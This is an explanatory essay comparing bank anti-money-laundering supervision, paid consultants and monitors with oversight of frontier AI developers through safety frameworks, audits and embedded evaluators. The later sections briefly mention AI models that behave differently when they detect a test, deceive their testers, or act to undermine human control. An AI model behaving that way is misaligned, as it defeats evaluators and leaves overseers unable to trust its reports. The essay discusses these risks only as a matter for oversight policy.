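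AI companies could warn each other about people they ban, but this would be difficult, given that OpenAI failed to spot the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account on its own service. It could also be unfair. In the earlier example of an imaginary chatbot company, 45 percent of the users whom reviewers referred to the police were innocent. If the company shared the names of the users it referred and its competitors banned them too, the innocent ones could lose access to every major chatbot without learning why. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to cooperate against customers who evade checks, and asked the government to explain how the companies could share information without breaking antitrust law.

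### Auditors who turn developers away

An auditor can also decide that a client isn't worth the risk. Suppose a large AI developer pays $5 million for an audit that costs the auditor $3 million, while a smaller developer pays $600,000 for one that costs $400,000. Each developer has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost its auditor $100 million, which is an expected loss of $500,000 per client. The auditor can therefore expect to make $1.5 million on the large developer and lose $300,000 on the small one, so it turns the small one away.

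Unlike the remittance firm, the small developer can solve the problem by paying more. The FRONTIER Act would require outside audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and such a company could easily afford another $300,000.

An IVO that lost its license over an unsafe model would lose its whole business, so it might refuse the developer whose models worried it most, at any price. There might be only two or three IVOs, because they would have just a handful of very large developers to serve. If there were three and two refused a developer, it would have to persuade the third or fail to meet its legal duty.

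Financial auditors have dropped a whole class of clients before. In December 2022, a month after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the accounting firm Mazars suspended its work for crypto companies worldwide. Mazars had been checking whether exchanges such as Binance held the assets they owed to customers. Binance said the four biggest accounting firms were unwilling to do this work. So customers had less independent information about exchanges when they most wanted it, and honest exchanges had trouble proving they were different from FTX.

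A company that careful auditors avoid can look for a careless one. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission shut down BF Borgers, an accounting firm with many small clients, for what it called a massive fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. The firm had failed to follow auditing standards and had faked records to hide this. Until then, its clients could show investors signed audit reports, just as other companies could.

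## How supervisors' inspections shape what banks do

A company can look for a careless auditor, but a bank has much less choice about its examiners. They work for the government, and the bank can't fire them for finding too many problems. Even so, HSBC's American bank, U.S. Bank and TD Bank each failed to check huge numbers of transactions during years when examiners were visiting them.

### The inspection cycle

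US law requires supervisors to examine most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller healthy ones, and to review the AML program each time. At the largest banks, resident examiners work through one area after another all year. The work follows a cycle:

1. Examiners read the bank's assessment of its own risks and its latest independent test, decide where to look, and ask for documents.
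2. They interview staff and check a sample of files.
3. They write up their findings. A serious one becomes a "matter requiring attention," which the bank must fix by an agreed date.
4. The bank carries out the fix, and examiners check it.
5. If the fix fails, or the problem is bad enough, the supervisor issues a public order. It may require new software, more staff and a review of old transactions.
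6. The supervisor and FinCEN may fine the bank, and prosecutors may charge it.

Most problems never get past the fourth step. Examination findings are confidential, so investors may learn of a weakness years after examiners find it.

The law requires supervisors to issue an order if a bank has no adequate AML program or hasn't corrected a problem with the program that they previously reported. But examiners decide whether something is a problem with the program or only a smaller deficiency, and whether a half-finished software project counts as correcting it.

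### What an examiner can see

Suppose an examiner at the bank in Ohio pulls the files on 40 alerts, including one about the moving company. She can check whether an analyst opened the alert on time, whether the notes explain the decision, and whether the bank filed its SAR within 30 days, but not whether the owner launders money. She would also have passed the file if the analyst had instead closed the alert with a tidy note about a landlord and three house clearances.

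Under their manual, US examiners should focus on how a bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, and should not second-guess individual decisions unless a failure is significant or the bank acted in bad faith. This protects banks from being judged in hindsight, but it also means that a bank is at more risk from failing to document a decision than from getting it wrong.

Sampling files works well for finding sloppy procedure. If analysts opened 10 percent of alerts late, a random sample of 40 would include at least one late alert more than 98 percent of the time. But a payment that the software never scanned can't raise an alert, so it won't appear in any sample of alerts, however large. To find it, an examiner would have to compare all the payments the bank processed with those that entered the monitoring system.

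A bank examiner can also defend criticism of a bank's documents more easily than criticism of its monitoring rules. If a suspicious activity report is four days late, the bank can't dispute that. But if she thinks the rules are too weak to catch launderers, the bank can reply that it knows its customers better than she does, and she probably can't name a launderer it missed.

### HSBC: more than 80 findings

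HSBC's American bank signed an agreement with its supervisors in 2003 to improve its AML program. The next year it took a national charter, which made the OCC its main supervisor, and the OCC ended the agreement in early 2006. Over about five years, OCC examiners recorded more than 80 AML matters requiring attention at the bank, according to a July 2012 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The OCC took no formal action on them until 2010.

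The Senate investigators blamed this partly on how the OCC assessed problems. Its examiners looked at one business at a time, so nobody added up the findings. The OCC treated AML failings as a consumer compliance matter instead of a sign of bad management. It also avoided citing a bank for breaking the law when only one required part of its AML program had failed. A bank could therefore collect dozens of findings without the OCC having to issue an order.

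HSBC gave Mexico its lowest risk rating, so it didn't monitor most wire transfers from there. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the bank. The OCC widened its examination only after law enforcement agencies began asking in 2009 about money passing through HSBC. It found problems including a backlog of 17,000 unreviewed alerts, and issued a public order in October 2010. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in a settlement that let it avoid a criminal conviction.

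The bank increased its full-time AML staff from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012. The OCC also began counting AML failings in its rating of a bank's management and letting examiners cite a violation when a single required part of a program failed.

### U.S. Bank: as many alerts as the staff could read

U.S. Bank adjusted its monitoring to fit the number of people it employed. According to the facts it accepted in its 2018 settlement with the Department of Justice, its software scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. Most banks would review everything above a chosen score, but U.S. Bank decided how many alerts to review. That number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown.

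A second set of tools used fixed rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six rules that typically produced the most. For wires, staff picked a few alerts to investigate. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers, perhaps including some duplicates, triggered wire alerts, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The bank knew what it was missing because it tested cases just below its alert thresholds, the tuning check that careful banks use to set them. In the year to November 2011, between 30 and 80 percent of the cases it tested under four of its rules warranted a SAR. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds but had nobody to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The employee who wrote the minutes recorded a false reason for stopping, partly because he knew the OCC could ask to see the minutes.

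The OCC knew part of this. Its examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials, including the AML officer, that fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff would get them into trouble. During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents listing monthly targets for alerts. But officials didn't reveal that staffing determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. The AML officer later described the program as an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

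New compliance officers arrived in 2012, but they didn't fix the problems quickly. One ordered an end to the cap on monthly scored alerts, but staff replaced it with a score threshold chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. In 2013 the OCC's chief examiner encouraged the bank's chief executive to talk to the new officers. The officers prepared slides that mentioned the caps, but the executive who oversaw AML compliance removed those references.

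In February 2014, the OCC assigned a new examiner who had previously worked at the bank. The examiner found evidence of the caps and kept asking about them. The OCC issued an order in October 2015, and the bank re-examined six months of transactions. It found 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more SARs, or about one for every 11 alerts. If the rest of the period from 2009 to 2014 was similar, the bank had failed to file roughly 20,000 SARs.

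The penalties came to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). U.S. Bank spent more than $200 million on its AML program and replaced the software. In 2020 FinCEN also fined a former risk executive, Michael LaFontaine. FinCEN's director said both subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps. Personal fines are rare, but an executive who is fined can't pass the cost on to shareholders.

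### TD Bank: adequate on paper

In September 2013 the OCC and FinCEN fined TD Bank $37.5 million for failing to report a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme in time. The OCC also told the bank to set up a procedure for adding monitoring rules when new risks appeared. TD added hardly any new rules over the next nine years. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2024, says that parts of the bank's program "appeared adequate on paper." The program had a qualified officer in charge, written policies and some working controls.

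But its software didn't scan domestic electronic transfers between banks, such as payroll deposits and bill payments, or most checks. From January 2018 to April 2024, it missed 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, or 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value. Many were harmless, but nobody had systematically studied which ones the bank could safely ignore.

Money was a large part of the reason. TD expected every department to keep its budget flat. It spent less on its American AML program in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose about 26 percent. In their annual self-assessments, the two executives in charge of AML praised themselves for staying within the "flat cost paradigm." FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) found that TD knowingly spent far less than similar banks.

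The criminals had little need to hide what they were doing. A man known to staff as David moved about $474 million through TD, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day, and gave employees gift cards. One branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Internal reports on cash activity repeatedly listed a company in his network among the bank's top customers, and the officer who received the reports asked for them quarterly instead of monthly.

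In 2015 the OCC told TD to monitor its high-risk customers more closely. TD started a project to do this, paused it in 2016 for lack of resources, and paused it again in 2017 partly because of cost. Managers told OCC examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the new monitoring rules were in development, but TD never introduced them. In 2018 the OCC also criticized TD's delays with AML technology and linked them to nearly all of TD's outstanding AML problems. In 2020 TD's internal auditors found that the bank still had no procedure for adding new rules, seven years after the OCC had asked for one.

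In July 2021, TD similarly reassured the OCC that it monitored Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, with two existing rules. Those rules flagged movements of at least $9,000 or $10,000 within five business days, but a personal customer could send only $10,000 a month by Zelle. TD's claim to monitor Zelle was true, but an examiner would have had to ask for the thresholds and compare them with Zelle's limits to find that the rules were nearly useless.

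The documents don't show that the OCC knew about the much larger gap until near the end. TD's coverage reports wrongly stated that the software covered domestic electronic transfers. In 2023, as the bank prepared to change software, a consultant warned that the new system would raise many more alerts because it would scan many more transactions. Over the next six months, executives saw at least four presentations on the difference, but no executive who saw them told a regulator. The bank began to deal with the gap only after a regulator learned of it. TD then said it had considered the transfers low-risk, but it couldn't find any record of analyzing the risk.

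TD agreed in October 2024 to pay $3.1 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal. That was more than its American banks had earned in all of 2023. It became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024). The OCC barred TD's American business from growing until it fixed its controls, and could make it shrink by up to 7 percent for each year it failed to do so. By then the bank had nearly doubled its AML staff in six months.

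In American Banker's *TD money-laundering scandal puts supervision back under the microscope*, banking analyst Karen Petrou said that supervisors had missed "blaring sirens" for 11 years and, by the time they acted, were afraid to shut down the country's tenth-largest bank. According to the article, the enforcement documents don't mention earlier supervisory notices, but TD's agreed facts describe the OCC's criticisms in 2013, 2015 and 2018. The OCC therefore knew about some of the problems, but it seems to have let the bank keep promising to fix them.

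### Small lapses and large failures

All three banks had a warning from a supervisor about a decade before they paid for the failures.

| Bank | Early warning | What led to action | Public order | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | 2003 agreement to improve its program | Inquiries from law enforcement, 2009 | 2010 | $1.9 billion, 2012 |
| U.S. Bank | 2008 advice to have its software independently checked | A new examiner, 2014 | 2015 | $613 million, 2018 |
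| TD Bank | 2013 finding about adding new rules | Criminal and regulatory investigations, public from 2023 | 2024 | $3.1 billion, 2024 |

These are three of the worst known cases, so they can't show how often supervisors tolerate large failures. Many banks presumably fix what examiners criticize, but those fixes don't appear in public reports.

The delay makes even an enormous fine a weak deterrent. Suppose a bank saves $100 million a year by neglecting its AML program and has a 20 percent chance of a $3 billion fine after ten years. It saves $1 billion, and its expected fine is only $600 million. Now suppose examiners always catch the neglect after two years and fine the bank $300 million. By then it has saved only $200 million. The smaller fine deters the bank better because it is certain and comes early.

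The executives have even less to fear, because they may have changed jobs before the tenth year. TD's executives also had the clear example of U.S. Bank, which settled in February 2018. At the time, a senior TD official assured an oversight committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, thoroughly tested cases below its thresholds. TD had mostly stopped doing so by then, and over the next five years it ran such tests on only one of its roughly 40 rules.

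Banks complain about the opposite problem, that examiners treat small lapses harshly. When FinCEN asked in 2020 how to make AML programs more effective, banks and others sent 111 comments. Some warned that unclear or inconsistent expectations from examiners made it hard to put staff where the risks were greatest, according to FinCEN (2026). A bank that can't predict what an examiner will criticize has good reason to document everything.

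The evidence for this complaint is weaker than the evidence of tolerance. It comes largely from banks, which would like less supervision, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from counting how often examiners dwell on trivia. The largest public fines have punished large failures. But TD's internal messages support one part of the complaint, that banks spend money on what examiners ask for. In late 2021 its managers decided to add no new rules without an "exposed risk or regulatory need," and called any others "regrettable spend."

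The two complaints are compatible. Suppose an examiner finds 20 late SARs and a monitoring system that can't handle new types of payment. The bank can hire a few temporary staff and clear the late SARs in a month, so the examiner has no reason to accept excuses. Replacing the system takes three years, and when the project slips, the bank can produce a revised plan that looks reasonable. The examiner may end up strict about the late reports and patient about the system, although the system matters far more.

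More paperwork can also hide a large failure. In September 2019, a committee at TD learned that the bank had never given a risk rating to 1.6 million customers, more than 200,000 of whom might be high-risk. The committee recommended against any special effort to rate them, partly because that would compete with other projects. Its members also discussed "align[ing] on messaging to regulators."

### The 2026 proposals

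On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed to change what supervisors look for. In the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had for too long asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork." The proposal separates whether a bank has established a sensible AML program from whether it carries the program out, two questions that examiners often mix. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes this as a way to focus on effectiveness over "mere technical compliance."

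Under FinCEN's proposed rule, if a bank has established a proper program, the agency would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026). A few late suspicious activity reports would presumably not qualify. Examiners and auditors would also have to avoid substituting their subjective judgment for a bank's reasonable view of its own risks.

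The OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the credit union regulator proposed matching rules at the same time (K2 Integrity, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join them but published a similar proposal on July 7. Under that proposal, the Fed would focus on significant or systemic failures rather than those Morrison Foerster's summary describes as "isolated, technical, or immaterial."

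Bank supervisors have said since 2020, in a joint statement, that isolated or technical problems will not ordinarily lead to a formal order, so this is a smaller change than it sounds. A binding rule would give banks more confidence, but they may worry as much about the private findings that come before an order as about the order itself.

Supporters expect banks to move staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. The accounting firm BDO sees relief for firms with sound programs and a stronger expectation that the programs work in practice. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says FinCEN also wants to remove disincentives to using AI. A bank may hesitate to let software close its weakest alerts if an examiner could punish it for one mistake among thousands.

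By 2024, TD Bank's failures were clearly systemic. But in 2018 an examiner would have seen an out-of-date list of risky countries, some late software projects and a promise to monitor high-risk customers soon, each of which could have passed for an isolated deficiency. Supervisors who wait until a failure is obviously systemic may act as late as they did with TD, unless someone considers the small findings together.

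The instruction to respect a bank's view of its own risks could cause similar trouble. TD defended its failure to monitor electronic transfers by saying it considered them low-risk, but it couldn't find any analysis behind that judgment. An examiner who deferred to TD without asking for the analysis would have left trillions of dollars unmonitored. The proposal protects only reasonable judgments, so examiners could still ask, but one who worries about seeming subjective may not.

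The proposal also does more to guard against overly strict supervisors than lenient ones. Pillsbury says that other supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before enforcement actions, but Gibson Dunn notes that they would not have to tell FinCEN when they decided not to act. In the HSBC case, the supervisor's serious mistake was failing to act. A rule requiring supervisors to notify FinCEN of important decisions to wait might have brought in a second opinion years earlier.

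None of this is in force yet. Comments on FinCEN's proposal closed on June 9, and as of October 26 Morrison Foerster still described the versions from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies as proposals. FinCEN's rule would take effect a year after the final version is issued, so banks will probably work under the current rule until at least late 2027.

Large fines have continued. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act. It had penalized the firm once before.

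### Checking an AI developer against its own promises

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the FRONTIER Act, annual auditors would mainly check that they do. Holding developers to their own frameworks spares the government from choosing safety tests that might be obsolete within a year and lets outsiders compare companies' promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

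Suppose one developer promises to test each new model on 500 questions about dangerous viruses and publish the score. Another promises never to release a model that gives a novice meaningful help with making a virus. The first can release a dangerous model and still keep its promise, as long as it publishes the bad score. The second might break its promise by accident, even after much more careful work. If California fines companies for breaking their promises, the second developer's lawyers will recommend wording more like the first's.

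Under SB 53, a developer can also change its promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. In May 2025, before the law existed, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that Claude Opus 4 would have to meet, about a week before releasing the model. The standard no longer covered theft by some insiders with access to systems that handle model weights. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since stopping such insiders is very hard. But an inspector who checked only whether the company had met its published standard would have judged it against the easier version.

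Even a demanding framework can lead an inspector to focus on documents. If a developer promises in its framework to test for biological risks before each release, the inspector can easily check that a test report exists and that a senior manager signed it before the release date. It is much harder to tell whether the testers tried seriously to get dangerous answers. And if an extra test that the framework doesn't mention keeps finding problems, the developer can drop it without breaking any promise, much as U.S. Bank stopped testing below its thresholds.

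AI supervisors have less reason to rely on documents, though. A bank examiner can't watch a customer launder money, but an inspector with access to a model can ask it for help with a weapon and read the answer. Such a test won't catch everything, especially if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, but it would provide evidence that the developer didn't write. SB 53 doesn't create a corps of examiners to run such tests, so California depends heavily on what developers disclose, employees report and outsiders notice.

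In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it didn't believe the model could. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

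The nonprofit's accusation shows how a dispute under such a law can depend on the meaning of a sentence that the company wrote and can later rewrite. A vague framework is therefore useful to a developer, because it sounds demanding when published and is hard to break. The accusation is not a finding by a regulator, though, and it doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

New York's law hasn't taken effect yet, but the Department of Financial Services, which will receive the reports, already punishes banks that hide information from it. In July 2026 it announced that Swedbank would pay $50 million for withholding information from an investigation that grew out of the 2016 Panama Papers leak. According to Morrison Foerster, the penalty was for the bank's lack of candor, not for its underlying AML conduct. The department could probably penalize an AI developer that hid an accident in the same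 way, but it would find it much harder to penalize one that honestly followed a weak framework.

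## What happens when the inspected firm pays its reviewer

Between 2013 and 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services also penalized three consultants, Deloitte, PwC and Promontory Financial Group, each of which had softened a report about a bank that was paying it. Examiners can be too patient with a bank, but they don't depend on it for future work.

### Testers, consultants and monitors

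The most routine outside check is the independent test of a bank's AML program. The bank in Ohio might pay an accounting firm $60,000 to spend three weeks checking whether analysts opened alerts on time and whether the monitoring software received every payment. If it uses its internal auditors instead, they can't also work on the AML program. US rules set no schedule, but the examiners' manual suggests a test every 12 to 18 months. The tester should report to the bank's board or a board committee, and examiners read the results before their next visit.

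A supervisor can order a bank to hire a consultant, usually to review several years of past transactions (a "lookback"). The bank picks the consultant, often subject to the supervisor's approval. Banks also commission lookbacks themselves when they expect trouble, hoping that regulators will trust the results.

Settlements with prosecutors or regulators may also require a monitor, who spends several years checking whether the bank keeps its promises. In federal criminal cases, the company typically proposes a few candidates and the Justice Department chooses one. TD Bank's 2024 plea agreement requires a monitor for three years, and its agreement with FinCEN that year requires one for four.

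| Reviewer | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can influence the text | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | Bank | Bank | Managers usually see a draft | Board and examiners |
| Consultant | Bank, often with the supervisor's approval | Bank | The bank and its lawyers often comment on drafts | Bank and supervisor |
| Monitor | Prosecutors or regulators, often from the bank's list | Bank | The bank can point out errors, but the monitor decides | Prosecutors, regulators and the bank's board |

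The bank pays all three, so payment alone can't explain why some reviewers are tougher than others.

### What the consultants took out

Standard Chartered, a British bank that handles many dollar payments in New York, agreed with regulators in 2004 to have a consultant review its old transactions, and it hired Deloitte. In a draft of its final report, Deloitte made a recommendation about "cover payments," in which a foreign bank sends the full details of a transfer straight to the recipient's bank and a less detailed message through New York to move the dollars. The New York bank may never learn who is paying whom. Deloitte explained in the draft how banks could manipulate the messages to evade money laundering controls.

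Standard Chartered objected, and Deloitte removed the recommendation. In an email, a senior Deloitte employee called the new text a "watered-down version" and said the original was too politically sensitive for both firms. The department also found that Deloitte had shown Standard Chartered confidential reports about other banks, but found no evidence that Deloitte had intentionally helped the bank break the law. In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to take no new consulting work for a year at institutions the department regulated.

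PwC's changes to a report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ were more serious. The bank had told employees to keep payment messages free of details that linked them to countries under US sanctions, so that filters in New York wouldn't stop the payments. In 2007 it hired PwC to search for payments that might have broken the sanctions, but PwC didn't learn of the instruction until the work was under way. PwC wrote in its draft report that it would have used a different approach had it known from the start. At the bank's request, PwC replaced this with a statement that the instruction would not have affected the completeness of its data.

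A regulator who read the draft would probably have asked PwC to search again, but the final report gave no reason to. PwC also cut several questions it had thought needed investigating and an English translation of the instruction, which referred to "enemy countries." In August 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million and, for two years, to take no new consulting work at institutions the department regulated. The bank paid the department $250 million in 2013 over the payments themselves and another $315 million in November 2014 for misleading regulators about them.

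By then a second consultant, Promontory, had finished its work for Standard Chartered. From about 2009 to 2011, it searched the bank's past transactions for dealings with sanctioned countries and gave regulators numerous reports and presentations, according to Promontory's 2015 settlement with the department, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*. The department later read the emails behind those reports and concluded that Promontory had toned down its language and left out unwelcome details, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers and sometimes on its own initiative. Export Law Blog, which thinks the department is overreaching, plays this down as changing "some words" for the bank's outside lawyers.

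The department first said it would deny Promontory access to confidential supervisory information, according to Shearman's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Report on Investigation* (2015). A consultant can do little for a troubled bank without that information, so this was close to a ban. Promontory accused the department of "regulatory overreach" (Zagaris, 2016) but settled about two weeks later. It paid $15 million and agreed to take no new work requiring such information for six months, according to Fox Business' *NY state bank regulator, consultant Promontory reach settlement agreement*. Standard Chartered had paid Promontory about $54.5 million for the review, so Promontory kept nearly $40 million before expenses.

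Compass Lexecon's *NY State Department of Financial Services Investigation of Promontory Financial Group* (2015) summarizes the opinion of Daniel Fischel, an economist hired in the dispute, that consultants and clients commonly talk to each other and that this can help consultants reach sound conclusions. He has a point, because a bank knows its own systems, and a consultant that never showed it a draft would make more mistakes. But a regulator who sees only the final report can't tell whether the bank corrected an error or deleted a warning. The Deloitte settlement partly addressed this by letting the department require a list of the bank's staff who had commented on drafts.

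The department found these changes while it was already investigating both banks for much larger offenses. Nobody knows how many consultants have softened reports about banks that never faced such an investigation.

### Two monitors

Standard Chartered also had a tough reviewer. Its 2012 settlement with the department required a monitor who reported directly to the department. The monitor found that the bank's software was failing to flag many high-risk payments, and in August 2014 the bank paid another $300 million. The bank paid for this review, as it had for Deloitte's and Promontory's, but it couldn't dismiss the monitor over findings it disliked.

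The public rarely sees what monitors find. Under HSBC's 2012 settlement, Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, spent several years checking the bank's AML controls worldwide. His first annual report, in January 2015, was about 1,000 pages long, and the Justice Department filed it with the court under seal. Later that year Hubert Dean Moore, a Pennsylvania man in a dispute with HSBC over his mortgage, wrote to the judge asking to see it.

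HSBC and the Justice Department opposed releasing the monitor's report. They argued that criminals could use it to find weak spots, and that bank employees and foreign regulators would be less candid with a monitor if the public might read the results. In 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version. An appeals court reversed him in July 2017, ruling that the report was not a judicial document because the judge had no continuing duty to supervise the settlement. Journalists at BuzzFeed News also sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2024 another appeals court told a lower court to reconsider whether releasing even parts of it would do harm.

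The objection about criminals is a persuasive reason to withhold a list of countries that HSBC monitored badly, but a much weaker reason to withhold a general verdict on whether the bank was keeping the promises that had spared it a conviction. The settlement expired in December 2017 and the Justice Department moved to drop the charges, but the public never saw the monitor's full assessment.

### An experiment with polluting factories

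A regulator could test how much it matters who chooses the reviewer by assigning consultants to some banks at random and letting the others choose their own. No regulator has tried this with banks, but the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a similar experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

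Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as a bank chooses its consultant. The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left about half under the old system, and moved the rest to a new one for two years. The new system had four parts:

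- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Other technicians revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

The researchers also took their own measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the true figure was 59 percent. The auditors had therefore reported at least 52 of every 59 violators as compliant, and many of the false readings were just below the limit.

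Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to factories under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

Factories in the new system got random assignment, pooled payment and rechecks all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus started a year later, but comparing the two years doesn't cleanly isolate its effect either, because by then auditors had also learned that the rechecks were real. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly on the factories that hadn't hired them, so the new system didn't work just by attracting more honest people.

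Honest reports presumably led factories to cut pollution because they expected the regulator, which could shut them down, to read the reports and respond. In a related experiment, the same economists and the regulator roughly doubled inspections at some factories, but average pollution hardly fell. The extra visits went to randomly chosen factories, while the regulator had already been aiming its usual visits at the worst ones. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random as part of its official system.

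Emissions are easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the readings. Two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, so a recheck is less likely to expose an evaluator who deliberately chose the more lenient interpretation. An AI company that picks its own evaluator may therefore benefit from a lenient judgment even if nobody falsifies a result.

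### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work inside their companies, although no law required it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

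METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of how it builds its models, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

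A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table lists each evaluator's specific terms, as the evaluator or OpenAI has described them.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
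| METR | Bad behavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks, unpaid; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's constraints. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But if Transluce found that an internal-only model had deceived its testers, it couldn't tell the public. That could matter a great deal, since a company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it. Transluce could tell the Safety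 and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report. A bank's independent tester also reports to the board, but bank examiners then read the report, and no government office is due to receive Transluce's.

Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that her team had ignored a warning from a monitoring tool, Apollo would have to find the warning in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it weakens one of the main reasons for putting evaluators in the building. *A Pilot Towards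 Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain limits on its conclusions essential to the arrangement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give evaluators "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the program fell far short of this, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's work looked like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

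Delaying publication can be sensible too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. An evaluator that discovers how to steal a model's weights should wait until the company has fixed the vulnerability. Delay is harder to justify when a model deceives its users, because people go on using it in the meantime.

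### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR's first big report on Anthropic shows how much redactions can remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August 2026 and held about 15 interviews with employees. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

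METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, far more than the narrow categories Anthropic had described in October. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for much of its conclusion.

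Earlier in the year, METR had seen less confidential information, and companies had removed less from its report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The more of a company's secrets an evaluator sees, the more the company will want to cut.

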